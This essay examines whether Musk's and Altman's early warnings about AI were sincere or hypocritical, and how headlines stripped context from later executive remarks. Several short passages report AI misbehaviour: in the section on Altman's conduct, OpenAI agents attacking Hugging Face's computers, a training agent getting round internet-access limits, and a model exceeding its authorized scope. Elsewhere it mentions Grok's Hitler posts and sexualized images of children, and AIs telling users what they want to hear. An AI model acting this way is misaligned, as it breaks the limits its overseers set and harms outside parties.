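The gift wasn't a great sacrifice, however. For somebody with $10 billion, giving away $10 million is like giving away $100 from savings of $100,000. Musk also got favourable publicity, and Galef's post lists stories in Wired, TechCrunch and Mashable, among others. But his MIT remark about a demon had already got him into the papers for free, so publicity alone doesn't explain the gift very well.

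People who argue for taking AI risk seriously often cite Musk's words together with his donations. *Superintelligence FAQ*, for instance, reports that Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million of his own money to study the danger. It leaves out his hedges, but pairing the two is sound, because the gift makes it reasonable to take the warning at face value. That would be much harder to justify if he had only made his remark about summoning the demon.

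Altman has a smaller record of spending on AI safety than Musk. It consists of the one investment he mentioned at the Airbnb conference, since the $100 billion he suggested was government money. In his post of 6 June 2015, Galef treated Altman's line about the end of the world as real concern, but he wasn't a neutral judge. He was writing for an institute that wanted people to worry about AI and was giving Musk's money to researchers who did. His post is good evidence that people worried about AI in 2015 thought Altman shared their concern, but it can't show that they were right.

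### The argument from timing

A reader commenting under *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* called the essays an honest account of Altman's views, particularly because he wrote them before he had money or a reputation at stake in advanced AI. The same argument applies to Musk, since neither man had an AI laboratory to promote when he gave his warning.

| Date | What happened |
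|---|---|
| June 2014 | Musk tells CNBC he owns AI shares to keep an eye on the field |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk's demon remark at MIT |
| 15 January 2015 | Musk's $10 million pledge |
| February and March 2015 | Altman's two essays |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman asks Musk about starting an AI project |
| 4 June 2015 | Altman's remark at the Airbnb conference |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman sends a detailed plan, and Musk agrees |
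| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI's public launch |

The dates support the argument fairly well for Musk, whose remark came seven months before Altman's email. They support it less well for Altman's famous line. He had no laboratory on 4 June 2015, when he told a room full of software developers that AI would probably end the world, but he was already thinking about hiring people to build it. He had suggested a laboratory to Musk ten days earlier, and less than three weeks after the remark he was proposing its staff, building and governors.

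That doesn't make the line an advertisement. He mentioned no project, at least in Weinberger's report, and "great companies" would have been an odd way to promote a nonprofit. The essays better support an argument from timing, because they came out about three months before he wrote to Musk about a laboratory. They are also more detailed and more serious, which makes them better evidence regardless of timing.

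Having no laboratory gave Altman and Musk one less reason to exaggerate, but they had others. Even in his essays, Altman had a stake in AI, because some of the start-ups his firm had funded used machine learning. He wrote that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he must have expected the good guys to include people he knew. Musk owned AI shares. Both were also known for seeing the future early, a reputation that a bold warning about AI could only improve.

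### What alarm could buy

Some critics argue that AI executives talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or because it distracts people from smaller harms that regulators could deal with now. The first charge doesn't fit 2014 and 2015 well, because Altman and Musk had no chatbot to sell then and both asked for regulation when nobody was threatening them with it.

If talk of doom were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies ought to have joined in too, but they mostly did the opposite. An email in the *OpenAI Email Archives* shows that in April 2016 the New York Times asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had called his fears "hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was overhyped. Zuckerberg and Bezos had plenty to gain from AI and evidently didn't think that frightening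 people would help.

But a newcomer may gain from alarm about AI even if an established company wouldn't. Google could hire researchers by paying them more, while a new nonprofit had to offer something else. The belief that AI was dangerous in the wrong hands gave researchers a moral reason to join an organization they trusted. Three days before OpenAI launched, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". On launch day, while DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, Altman wrote to Musk that the new recruits were joking that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

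So alarm could be useful to them, and they knew that a sense of mission helped with hiring. But neither of the two opening summaries that Musk and Altman drafted for that announcement mentions extinction or any other danger. In them, the two men promise to benefit humanity and to keep AI out of the hands of the few. If they had adopted their fear of AI as a recruiting tool, the announcement was the obvious place to use it.

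Musk's private emails also fit his public warnings. In February 2016, during a discussion about salaries, he told Altman and their colleague Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. They already worked with him, so he had no need to impress them with his fears. He was clearly afraid of a rival as well as of AI itself, and it isn't always possible to tell which was worrying him.

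Musk very probably believed in October 2014 that AI was a grave danger. He said so both before and after that date, and he gave $10 million to people who were trying to do something about it. Altman probably believed it too in June 2015, though more of the evidence for him consists of things he said or wrote. The essays, the emails and the donation support these conclusions even without Musk's remark about the demon or Altman's about great companies.

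### Belief then and belief now

All of this evidence is about 2014 and 2015, so it can't show what either man believes today. Both have since sounded more optimistic. Just before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and by 2026 Musk was predicting abundance.

They may have changed their minds for good reasons. Altman admitted in 2015 that it was very hard to know how close such machines were, and someone who has watched real systems being built for ten years knows things they couldn't have known then. They may also have found it easier to stop worrying once they had companies to run. In either case, a joke Altman made in 2015 is weak evidence of whether he fears AI in 2026, however sincerely he meant it.

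## Do the remarks show hypocrisy?

Musk and Altman both went on to build the technology they had warned about, and many people think this makes them hypocrites. Set out in steps, the charge is very short:

1. He said that AI could destroy humanity.
2. He builds AI.
3. So he is a hypocrite.

Musk and Altman aren't hypocrites merely because they warn about AI and also build it. The charge requires a further premise, that their warnings implied nobody should build it. Similarly, a mountain guide who tells her clients that a route has killed people isn't a hypocrite when she leads them up it. She would be one if she had told everybody to stay off the route, or had let people think she would never go near it.

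### The missing premise

At MIT, Musk said that people should be very careful with AI and that he was coming round to some regulatory oversight. Asking for oversight would make little sense if he thought AI shouldn't be developed at all. Digital Trends attributed that view to him when it called AI a technology that he "wants nothing to do with". Anyone who believed that report would naturally feel cheated when he helped to found OpenAI.

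The best evidence for the premise of the hypocrisy charge is Musk's comparison of developing AI to summoning a demon, since such stories usually teach that the demon should not be summoned at all. But he had asked for oversight just before making the comparison, which favours a milder reading.

Even on the milder reading, Musk was making fun of a man who is sure that his own precautions will work. Musk can build AI without contradicting himself, but he can't very well be sure that he has it under control. So the remark supports a narrower charge of hypocrisy, which depends on whether he has been careful and accepted oversight.

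Altman's line is weaker evidence of hypocrisy because it makes two forecasts, one about the world and one about companies, without saying what anyone should do. His standards are in the essays he published that spring, where he asked the government to monitor companies developing advanced AI.

### Critics who use the quotations

Semana, a Colombian magazine, made the charge fairly gently in August 2026. It presented the demon remark alongside xAI, its chatbot Grok and Colossus, the supercomputer that trains Grok, and questioned whether Musk's words and actions were consistent. Its account of the MIT answer includes the holy water and the overconfident summoner but leaves out the request for oversight. It also merges the answer with Musk's 2017 remark to American state governors that AI is a "fundamental risk" to civilization. As a result, the warning looks more sweeping than the one he gave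 at MIT.

Semana concluded that Musk seemed to have left his image as an alarmist behind. Legum (2026) reported in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that within weeks Musk told a podcast that the danger of AI was "very significant at this point".

After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Altman published a blog post asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer in the spring of 2026, replied that Altman and his fellow chief executives had spent ten years escalating it. Musk's demon remark is one of several examples in the column, and the argument would hold without it. The column also quotes Altman's 2015 essay, but not his Airbnb line. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Altman had frightened the public, was now asking for calm, and ran a company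 that fought regulation. He didn't object to Altman's building AI after warning about it.

Other critics make arguments that don't depend on the old remarks. Legum relays a suggestion by the venture capitalist Roger McNamee that Anthropic and OpenAI might be using safety as a pretext to get the government to ban cheaper open-source competitors. That argument is about the companies' finances in 2026, so it can't show that Musk and Altman were insincere when they talked about AI in 2014 and 2015.

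### Musk's conduct since 2015

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left its board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit company the next year, according to Boursorama's *OpenAI fait appel à un avocat spécialisé dans le contentieux*. None of this conflicts with what he said at MIT, since funding a nonprofit lab with safety among its aims is one way of being careful.

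Musk's conduct in March 2023 is harder to defend. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Musk signed it, though he had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. He launched the company publicly in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. Semana describes a request for a pause that turned into competition, but it is worse for Musk that he had already registered the company when he signed.

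Musk didn't strictly break the letter's terms. The six months were over by November, and the first Grok scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. But hypocrisy means seeming better than you are, and people who saw his name on an appeal for restraint would have thought him more restrained than he was, since he was setting up a competitor. This is the strongest case against him, and it rests on a letter he signed more than eight years after the demon remark.

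Musk's record on care is also poor. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, complains that Grok spouted racist beliefs and called itself an incarnation of Adolf Hitler. Legum cites a Canadian Center for Child Protection review that found Grok had created dozens of sexualized pictures of children at users' request. Musk had told people to be very careful, and these are failures of control, though they don't threaten human survival.

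Musk's record on oversight is mixed. In 2024 he publicly backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for the most advanced AI companies. Platformer reported that by 2026 his company was suing Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination. According to Legum, it was also asking a court to block a Minnesota law against nonconsensual AI-generated nude images. Of the three, the California bill is closest to what he seemed to have in mind at MIT, where he was talking about threats to human existence. Someone can want that kind of regulation and oppose the other kinds without hypocrisy, although his opposition also serves his business, since the laws he fights are the ones that constrain Grok.

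### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk has also accused Altman of betraying a public promise. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, claiming that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had turned a charity founded to benefit humanity into a business that made them rich. When the case went to trial in Oakland, California, Musk testified in April 2026 about the worries that had led him to help start OpenAI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had sued too late.

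The jury found that Musk's claims had come too late. It did not decide whether Altman had kept his promises or whether Musk's complaint was sincere. Lateness was the first question on the verdict form, and jurors had to skip the remaining questions if they answered yes, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

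Musk overstated the case in the other direction. The verdict leaves open whether Altman and Brockman stole a charity, but he claimed in a post that there was no question they had, and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits*, 2026).

The jury found that Musk knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to a New York Times report cited in Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He sued three years later, when ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and he had his own chatbot to sell. The timing gives some support to the view that he was attacking a competitor. But people delay suing former colleagues for many reasons, and a complaint can be justified even if it helps the business of the person making it.

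Musk said he would appeal, but he had not yet filed when Mondaq's article appeared, some time after 10 August. His competition claims in the same case were still open then, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute.

Musk's companies brought a separate suit in Texas in August 2025, complaining that OpenAI's deal with Apple shut Grok out of the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported in late November that the trial is set for 15 March 2027. This commercial complaint is compatible with Musk's complaint in Oakland that OpenAI had become a business, because he was objecting to the conversion of a charity he had paid for, and xAI wasn't that charity. Together, though, the two complaints make it harder to see him as a disinterested guardian of OpenAI's mission.

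### Altman's conduct since 2015

Altman's forecast of great companies came true for OpenAI. By the spring of 2026, its last reported revenue was running at $25 billion a year, according to Platformer. The growth isn't evidence of hypocrisy, because he had never said that nobody should make money from AI.

OpenAI's lobbying is more awkward because it concerns something Altman had asked for. In 2015 he wanted companies to show regulators what their most powerful systems could do. Platformer reports that OpenAI has since lobbied against California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It has also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for serious harm caused by its models, provided it hadn't acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports.

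OpenAI said in response to SB 1047 that rules of this kind should come from the federal government. That fits the essay, which was about national regulation. It doesn't explain the lobbying in Europe, or why a company that wants oversight would also want protection from lawsuits. The charge that Altman is a hypocrite is better supported by comparing those two positions with the essay than by quoting the Airbnb line, which adds nothing to the case.

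OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 counts partly in his favour. The company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

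Pausing puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, and a company that only wanted to sound careful would have little reason to do it while its competitors carried on. But OpenAI paused after incidents that had already embarrassed it, and a company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has reasons to stop besides concern for humanity. The pauses are what one would expect from a developer who means to be careful, but they won't satisfy a critic who thinks that developer shouldn't be building AI in the first place.

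That September, Altman also gave his critics a much better quote than the Airbnb line. Shontell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that he told Fortune's editor-in-chief that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop. By that very strict standard, anyone who thinks the systems he is building carry even a small chance of killing everybody ought to stop. To show that Altman is a hypocrite, a critic would need to know how likely he now thinks catastrophe is. Shontell gives estimates for Musk (10 to 20 percent) and for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (10 to 25 percent), but none for Altman.

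### "Somebody will build it anyway"

The main defence of both men is that dangerous AI is coming whatever they do, so careful people should build it first. Altman made this argument in his May 2015 email to Musk, months before OpenAI existed and ten days before the Airbnb conference, so he didn't invent it afterwards to excuse himself. It also explains why he saw no contradiction in predicting the end of the world within two weeks of planning a laboratory.

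The defence assumes that someone else would build the technology, that the outcome depends on who does, and that the speaker is more careful than the competition. Musk offered a version of it in August 2026 to the staff of Cursor, a company just bought by SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. According to Landymore, who was relaying a report by The Information, Musk told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first.

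Landymore thinks this makes no sense, because if nobody can control the AI, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. He adds that Musk didn't even claim he would be the safest developer, as Anthropic claims about itself. This is a good objection to the argument as reported. Musk might reply that a developer can shape an AI's goals before it escapes control, much as parents influence children they won't always be able to command. But that reply is a reconstruction, and the public knows what Musk told the staff only at third hand. If the report is accurate, he has moved from warning about the people who would build such an AI to arguing that he should build it himself.

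A more general objection is that the defence takes the race for granted while also intensifying it. In a comment under the forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a former climate activist wrote that the leaders in the race were all "AI Safety companies". He added that ChatGPT had drawn billions into the field from people who would otherwise have ignored AI, and that a professor at Peking University had just urged China to go all in to beat the United States.

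Musk helped start OpenAI because he didn't trust Google with AI, and then he started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Each new laboratory gives the next founder another reason to say that somebody will build AI anyway, and over time this becomes true partly because so many careful people have said it. This is a strong objection to Altman and Musk's defence, but it doesn't show hypocrisy. A person can honestly believe a bad argument, so if the defence is wrong, they made a terrible mistake but weren't necessarily pretending.

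One test of whether someone believes the defence or is merely using it is whether they support rules that slow everybody down. A developer who races only because others are racing should welcome such rules, since they remove his reason to race. Musk's support for SB 1047 therefore counts in his favour, while OpenAI's lobbying against the bill counts against Altman. Legum reported that both men endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow the pace of development, though Legum thought Amodei's proposals rather toothless.

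The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about the industry as a whole. It finds that the founders' fears of extinction look genuine, but that the technology industry broadly opposes regulation.

### Change of mind, weakness of will and cynicism

People's actions can conflict with their words for reasons other than hypocrisy, such as a change of mind. Musk doesn't seem to have decided after 2014 that AI was safe. He was still warning people in September 2026, when by Legum's account he more or less agreed that there was a one-in-ten chance of AI causing human extinction. But he did change his view of what to do. At MIT he talked about regulators, and a year later he was helping to start a laboratory.

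The order of events may make Musk and Altman look worse than they should. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* describes experiments by Barden and colleagues, who found that people judge someone more hypocritical for stating a standard and then breaking it than for breaking it and then stating it. In the second case, they assume the person has reformed. Musk and Altman warned about AI first and built it afterwards. Someone who had built AI for ten years and then warned that it was dangerous would probably get credit for honesty.

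Weakness of will means failing to keep to a standard one sincerely holds, as when a man who has sworn off gambling buys a lottery ticket. It is a poor explanation for founding an AI company, which takes years of hiring and fundraising. It might explain smaller lapses, such as a developer releasing a model earlier than planned because a competitor was about to release one.

An open cynic admits what he is doing. He may behave worse than a hypocrite, but he doesn't deceive anyone about his character. Altman's 2015 sentence, which paired a warning about AI with a prediction of "great companies", can sound openly cynical, and so can some of what he says now. In September 2026 he told an Axios reporter that the next AI models would be "sobering for everybody", and four days later he told the same reporter that this was the best time in the world to start a company.

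Altman's claims in the two interviews can both be true, and he made them publicly to the same person. These are better arguments against hypocrisy than the one in The Next Web's article. *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* says that the gap between the interviews "is not hypocrisy" because OpenAI is managing two audiences. That is a weak defence, since hypocrites also tell each audience what suits it.

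### Why people dislike hypocrites

Psychologists have tested why hypocrites annoy people. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the reason is false signaling. When people condemn something, listeners assume they don't do it themselves, so hypocrites get credit for virtue they don't have.

The first of five studies gave 619 participants stories about wrongdoing, such as cheating in a chemistry exam or taking drugs on an athletics team. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do that".

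The third study compared hypocrites with liars. In one story, Becky and a friend discuss an acquaintance who downloads music illegally. Depending on the version, Becky says that this is morally wrong, she says that she doesn't do it, or the story gives no reply. She then goes online and downloads music illegally. Participants rated her, and characters in three similar stories, on a sliding scale where higher was better. A later replication used the same stories.

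| What the character said beforehand | Original study (451 people) | Replication (338 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 47 |
| "I don't do it" | 36 | 36 |
| "It is morally wrong" | 32 | 35 |

Hypocrites were rated worst in both the original study and the replication, but in the second the gap between hypocrites and liars was small enough to be due to chance. The replication had too few participants to detect a small difference reliably. The safer conclusion is that people dislike hypocrites about as much as liars, and perhaps a little more.

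The fourth study is the most relevant to Altman. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. In the fifth study, hypocrites admitted to an unrelated wrong of similar seriousness, and this didn't help them. So confessing helped only when it corrected the false impression that they didn't do what they condemned.

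Candour doesn't always help a speaker, though. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog, Landy and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people, in which speakers were judged more harshly for saying that it is sometimes all right to lie, even when they behaved accordingly. According to a summary from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, admitting to such moral nuance can hurt a person's reputation more than hypocrisy does. The speakers in these studies were saying that the rule against lying had exceptions, not confessing that they had broken it.

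*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people tend to point out inconsistency in others when they want to dismiss an unwelcome message. Someone who doesn't want to worry about AI could say that Musk builds it himself, so it can't be very dangerous. That is a bad argument, because a hypocrite's warning may be true. But plenty of critics don't use the charge this way. Platformer's columnist, for example, accepted the executives' warnings and wanted them to act accordingly.

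### Was Altman's line a confession?

Altman only partly resembles the honest hypocrites in the fourth study, who condemned something and admitted doing it. He named the danger and the profit in one sentence, but he didn't condemn anything, and he predicted great companies without saying that any would be his. His listeners knew that he invested in start-ups and could work out that he stood to gain, but they couldn't have known that he had just proposed an AI laboratory to Musk.

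If Jordan and colleagues are right that people resent hypocrites for taking credit they don't deserve, Altman also had little to confess, because hardly anyone at the Airbnb conference can have thought the joke made him look virtuous. The joke is closer to open cynicism than to hypocrisy. He claimed more virtue six months later, when he helped launch OpenAI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. The joke was about other people's companies, so it can't count as an advance confession that OpenAI would become a business or lobby against regulation.

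Even the honest hypocrites in the experiment were only partly forgiven. After confessing, they were judged the same as people who had done the same thing and said nothing, so the confession did not excuse the act itself. If Altman believed that AI would probably end the world and still helped to build it, his part in building it is a more serious complaint than hypocrisy. Whether that complaint is fair depends on whether somebody else would have built it anyway, and on whether he has made it any safer.

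## Have later remarks by executives lost their context in the same way?

Altman, Musk and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, have made later remarks about AI disaster that reporters turned into headlines. Most of these are easier to check than Altman's 2015 line, because anyone can read a transcript that includes the question. Readers are also less likely to mistake the speaker's job, since all three were by then running companies that build AI.

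### "Lights out for all of us"

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, Connie Loizos interviewed Altman in front of an audience for StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter. When she took questions, someone asked him for his best-case and worst-case scenarios for AI, and he described the worst case in reply.

Altman said the bad case for AI was "like lights out for all of us", but he had begun with the best case and spent longer on it, according to the machine transcript in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023). He imagined AI helping people discover more in one year than humanity had in 70,000, and probes setting off to explore the whole universe. He said the good case was so good that anyone who talked about it would sound like "a really crazy person".

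Then he said that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse, in which somebody gets hold of a very powerful system. He made fun of the idea that an AI "wakes up and decides to be evil", and said that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe such a machine. But he said that nobody could overstate the importance of safety work, and that he wanted to see "much much more" of it.

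"Lights out" was the part of the remark that spread. The headline of Bove (2023), *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both …*, is itself a fair summary, calling the future "both awesome and terrifying" and introducing the quotation with "If it goes badly". Shin, writing that June, placed the remark under "Goodbye humanity". She kept the sentence about misuse but left out the good case and the plea for safety work.

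PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out …'* made a more serious change, because its headline joins two dangers that Altman seems to have kept apart. He said he was *more* worried about misuse in the short term, which only makes sense if misuse was different from the bad case he had just described. He also called misuse "super bad", which is much milder than lights out for everyone. The mistake is easy to make, though, because he moved from one danger to the other with no pause that shows in print. The two can also overlap. If a thief stole a powerful model and ran it recklessly, the theft would be misuse, but the model might then do things that neither the thief nor its makers wanted.

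Altman gave no odds for either case, but "lights out" sounds like a forecast without the question and the good case. The remark is not much less alarming with them included. When asked how badly AI could go, the head of OpenAI said it could be the end of everyone, and he concluded that people should be doing far more to prevent it. Readers who took the headline to mean he thought extinction was possible understood him correctly.

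### Pichai's "pretty high" risk

On his long-form interview podcast in June 2025, Lex Fridman asked Pichai for his p(doom), a half-joking term for the probability that AI destroys human civilization. Fridman called the concept ridiculous and put his own figure at about 10 percent.

Pichai didn't give a number for p(doom). In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he said that a large organization can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards the same goal, but that humanity is very hard to organize that way. He argued, however, that if p(doom) were really high, everyone would at some point agree to prevent disaster, so the danger had a "self-modulating aspect". He ended by saying that he was optimistic, that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and that he had a lot of faith in humanity to rise to the occasion.

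He was talking about two different quantities. The underlying risk is the chance of disaster if people don't respond to the danger, and p(doom) is the chance that remains once they do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the underlying risk is 40 percent and that people would avert the disaster nine times out of ten. Then p(doom) is 4 percent, and someone could call the underlying risk pretty high and still be optimistic about p(doom).

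Windows Central's headline lost this distinction. It said Pichai claimed that the *probability* of AI causing existential doom is pretty high, but he had declined to give a probability. The headline does add that he is banking on humanity to rally against an "imminent catastrophe", though he had said nothing about when one might happen. Shortly before quoting him, the article also says that multiple reports suggest a 99.999999 percent probability that AI could end humanity, which makes "pretty high" look like agreement with that figure.

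iGotOffer's *Sundar Pichai, Google CEO, Warns of a “Fairly High Risk” that AI …* changed the words as well. It has "fairly high" in quotation marks where he said "pretty high", perhaps because somebody translated the sentence into another language and back. The difference is trivial. The headline does more harm by making a warning out of an answer that was mostly about why he was hopeful. PPC Land (2025) shows that a writer could report the remark without this problem. Its article quotes the same phrase about the underlying risk but explains the self-modulating argument first.

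The strangest version is in the podcast's own transcript. The episode opens with a highlight from later in the conversation, in which Pichai is transcribed as saying he is optimistic, "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Read as one sentence, this is a denial. In the full answer 43 minutes later, the words "but that doesn't mean" are missing and he plainly says that the risk is high. He most likely began a sentence with "but that doesn't mean", abandoned it and started again with "I think the underlying risk", so a dash after "mean" would have prevented the confusion. The denial wouldn't make sense, since nobody would expect an optimist to think the risk was high. He also goes on to say "but" he has faith in humanity, which needs a high risk to contrast with.

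The context changes what Pichai was predicting, but it isn't entirely comforting. His optimism depends on people noticing the danger in time and then cooperating, which he had just said was hard to get humanity to do. Earlier in the interview, he had described AI as progressing so fast that nobody could see its limit, which leaves little time to notice the danger. Fridman replied that the answer was really well put and didn't ask what would happen if people noticed too late.

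### Altman and the Manhattan Project

In July 2025, the comedian Theo Von interviewed Altman for about an hour and a half on his podcast, *This Past Weekend*. Von had been watching the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who said that some AIs tell users what they want to hear and that some were developing languages people couldn't understand. Von asked Altman how OpenAI curbed such behavior and what it felt like.

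Altman answered only the part of the question about feelings. In the machine transcript of This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), he said that there are moments when scientists look at their creation and ask, "what have we done?" His example was the Manhattan Project scientists watching the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and he said that people working on AI had that feeling "in a very deep way". He added that they thought AI was going to be great, but that there were clearly real risks and they just didn't know.

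Von said, "Dear God, man." Altman then offered what he called a less dramatic example, the transistor, which made computers possible and is now in so many things that people never think about it. "I do think that's what AI is going to be like," he said.

News coverage turned Altman's comparison about people who work on AI into a comparison about a product. OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5, and TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* reported that Altman had compared GPT-5 to the Manhattan Project. Windows Central wrote that he had compared the model's development to it. Both outlets quoted him as saying that the model "feels very fast". The American Bazaar added a line about there being no adults in the room, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’ …*, took a headline from another part of the conversation.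 Altman had said something close to each of these things, but usually about a different subject.

| The phrase | What the coverage applied it to | What Altman was discussing |
|---|---|---|
| "very fast" | GPT-5 (TechRadar, Windows Central) | The last few months. Von had asked whether AI was moving too fast for him. |
| The Manhattan Project | GPT-5 or its development (TechRadar, Windows Central) | How people who work on AI feel about it |
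| "no adults in the room" | A lack of regulation (The American Bazaar) | Growing up and finding that nobody knows where everything is going |
| "No one knows what happens next" | His fears for humanity (Lichtenberg) | Future jobs. Von had asked whether there would still be historians. |

The coverage had some basis in what Altman said. When Von asked about his fears, Altman said that he had tested GPT-5 that morning on an emailed question he didn't quite understand, and it had answered perfectly. He said he sat back and felt "useless relative to the AI", but quickly got over it and moved on. The feeling he described is closer to being outclassed at work than to watching an atomic bomb go off. When he told Von that he was scared, he was talking about the harm that AI companions might do to people's mental health.

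Altman seems to have used "this weird emergent thing" to mean the way new kinds of work appear without anybody planning them, but Lichtenberg's headline uses it to mean AI. Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI to help with the first draft and that an editor had verified the article's accuracy. Every word in quotation marks is in the transcript, so checking the wording alone wouldn't have caught the change in meaning.

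Leaving out the transistor also changed the meaning, because Altman ended by saying that AI would be like it. He may have chosen it to calm Von down. But he had brought up the atomic bomb himself and never took it back, so the transistor only partly softens his remark. Restoring the question also shows that Altman never explained how OpenAI deals with deceptive AIs, which may be more worrying than the comparison that made the news.

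### Musk and the launch of Grok 4

Musk's company xAI presented its new model, Grok 4, in a livestream on 9 July 2025. Musk had been talking about a future economy thousands or even millions of times bigger than today's, which he expected "if civilization doesn't self annihilate", and he brought up his worries about AI without being asked.

The machine transcript in Elon Musk Thinking's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025) is slightly garbled here, but the meaning is clear. Musk said he had been worried at times, because creating an intelligence far greater than our own was unnerving, and he wondered whether it would be bad or good for humanity. He thought it would be good, or "most likely" good. But he said he had more or less made his peace with the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". A colleague then said, "So yeah, yeah,"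 and moved on to the shortage of training data.

The last sentence was the one people quoted, and this time some reporters kept the hedge. Fortune (2025) included his prediction that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and so did Scientific American (2025), with the word "probably" set off by a dash. Both handled the remark more carefully than The Independent had handled Musk's guess in 2014.

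Another remark from the same launch lost more of its context. Musk said that the pace of progress was "in some ways a little terrifying" but remarkable. CBS News kept "a little" in its paraphrase but quoted only the word "terrifying". In an article about the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who thought the launch demanded everyone's full attention, TheBlaze (2025) reported only that Musk had described the development as "terrifying", without "a little". A week after the launch, that article was among the documents for a hearing in the US House of Representatives.

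If reporters had dropped "most likely it'll be good", Musk would have sounded as if he expected a disaster and looked forward to watching it. The full quote shows that he thought a good outcome was most likely, but it is still disturbing. People normally reconcile themselves to things they can't change, such as growing old. Musk was consoling himself about a technology that he was paying people to build as fast as possible, by saying that he would get to watch if it turned out badly for everybody.

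Some of the context makes the remark look worse. CBS News noted that the launch came a day after the previous version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network. But Musk also spent part of the presentation on safety, comparing AI to a "super genius child" that would eventually outsmart its parents but could still learn to be truthful and honourable. That is a reasonable hope, though an odd one to express so soon after Grok's posts.

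Musk may well have been half joking, and he didn't say that he would go ahead even if he knew the result would be bad. But the remark fits awkwardly with the demon story. The man with the pentagram was a fool because he was sure he could control what he summoned, whereas Musk in 2025 was developing AI without that certainty.

### Musk and the next ten years

The fifth remark, from September 2026, can't show how Musk's wording changed because the report, by the Turkish news outlet TRT Haber, quotes the exchange in Turkish translation. The translation is good enough to show the order in which he said things.

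Somebody asked Musk whether we would all be dead within ten years. The question made sense that month because Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, had said that some people building AI systems seriously believed the technology could kill humanity within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the argument about extinction had spread well beyond the industry.

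Musk replied that he didn't want to disappoint anyone, but we were all going to die someday. The joke let him avoid saying yes or no by changing the question from whether everyone will die together to whether each person will die eventually.

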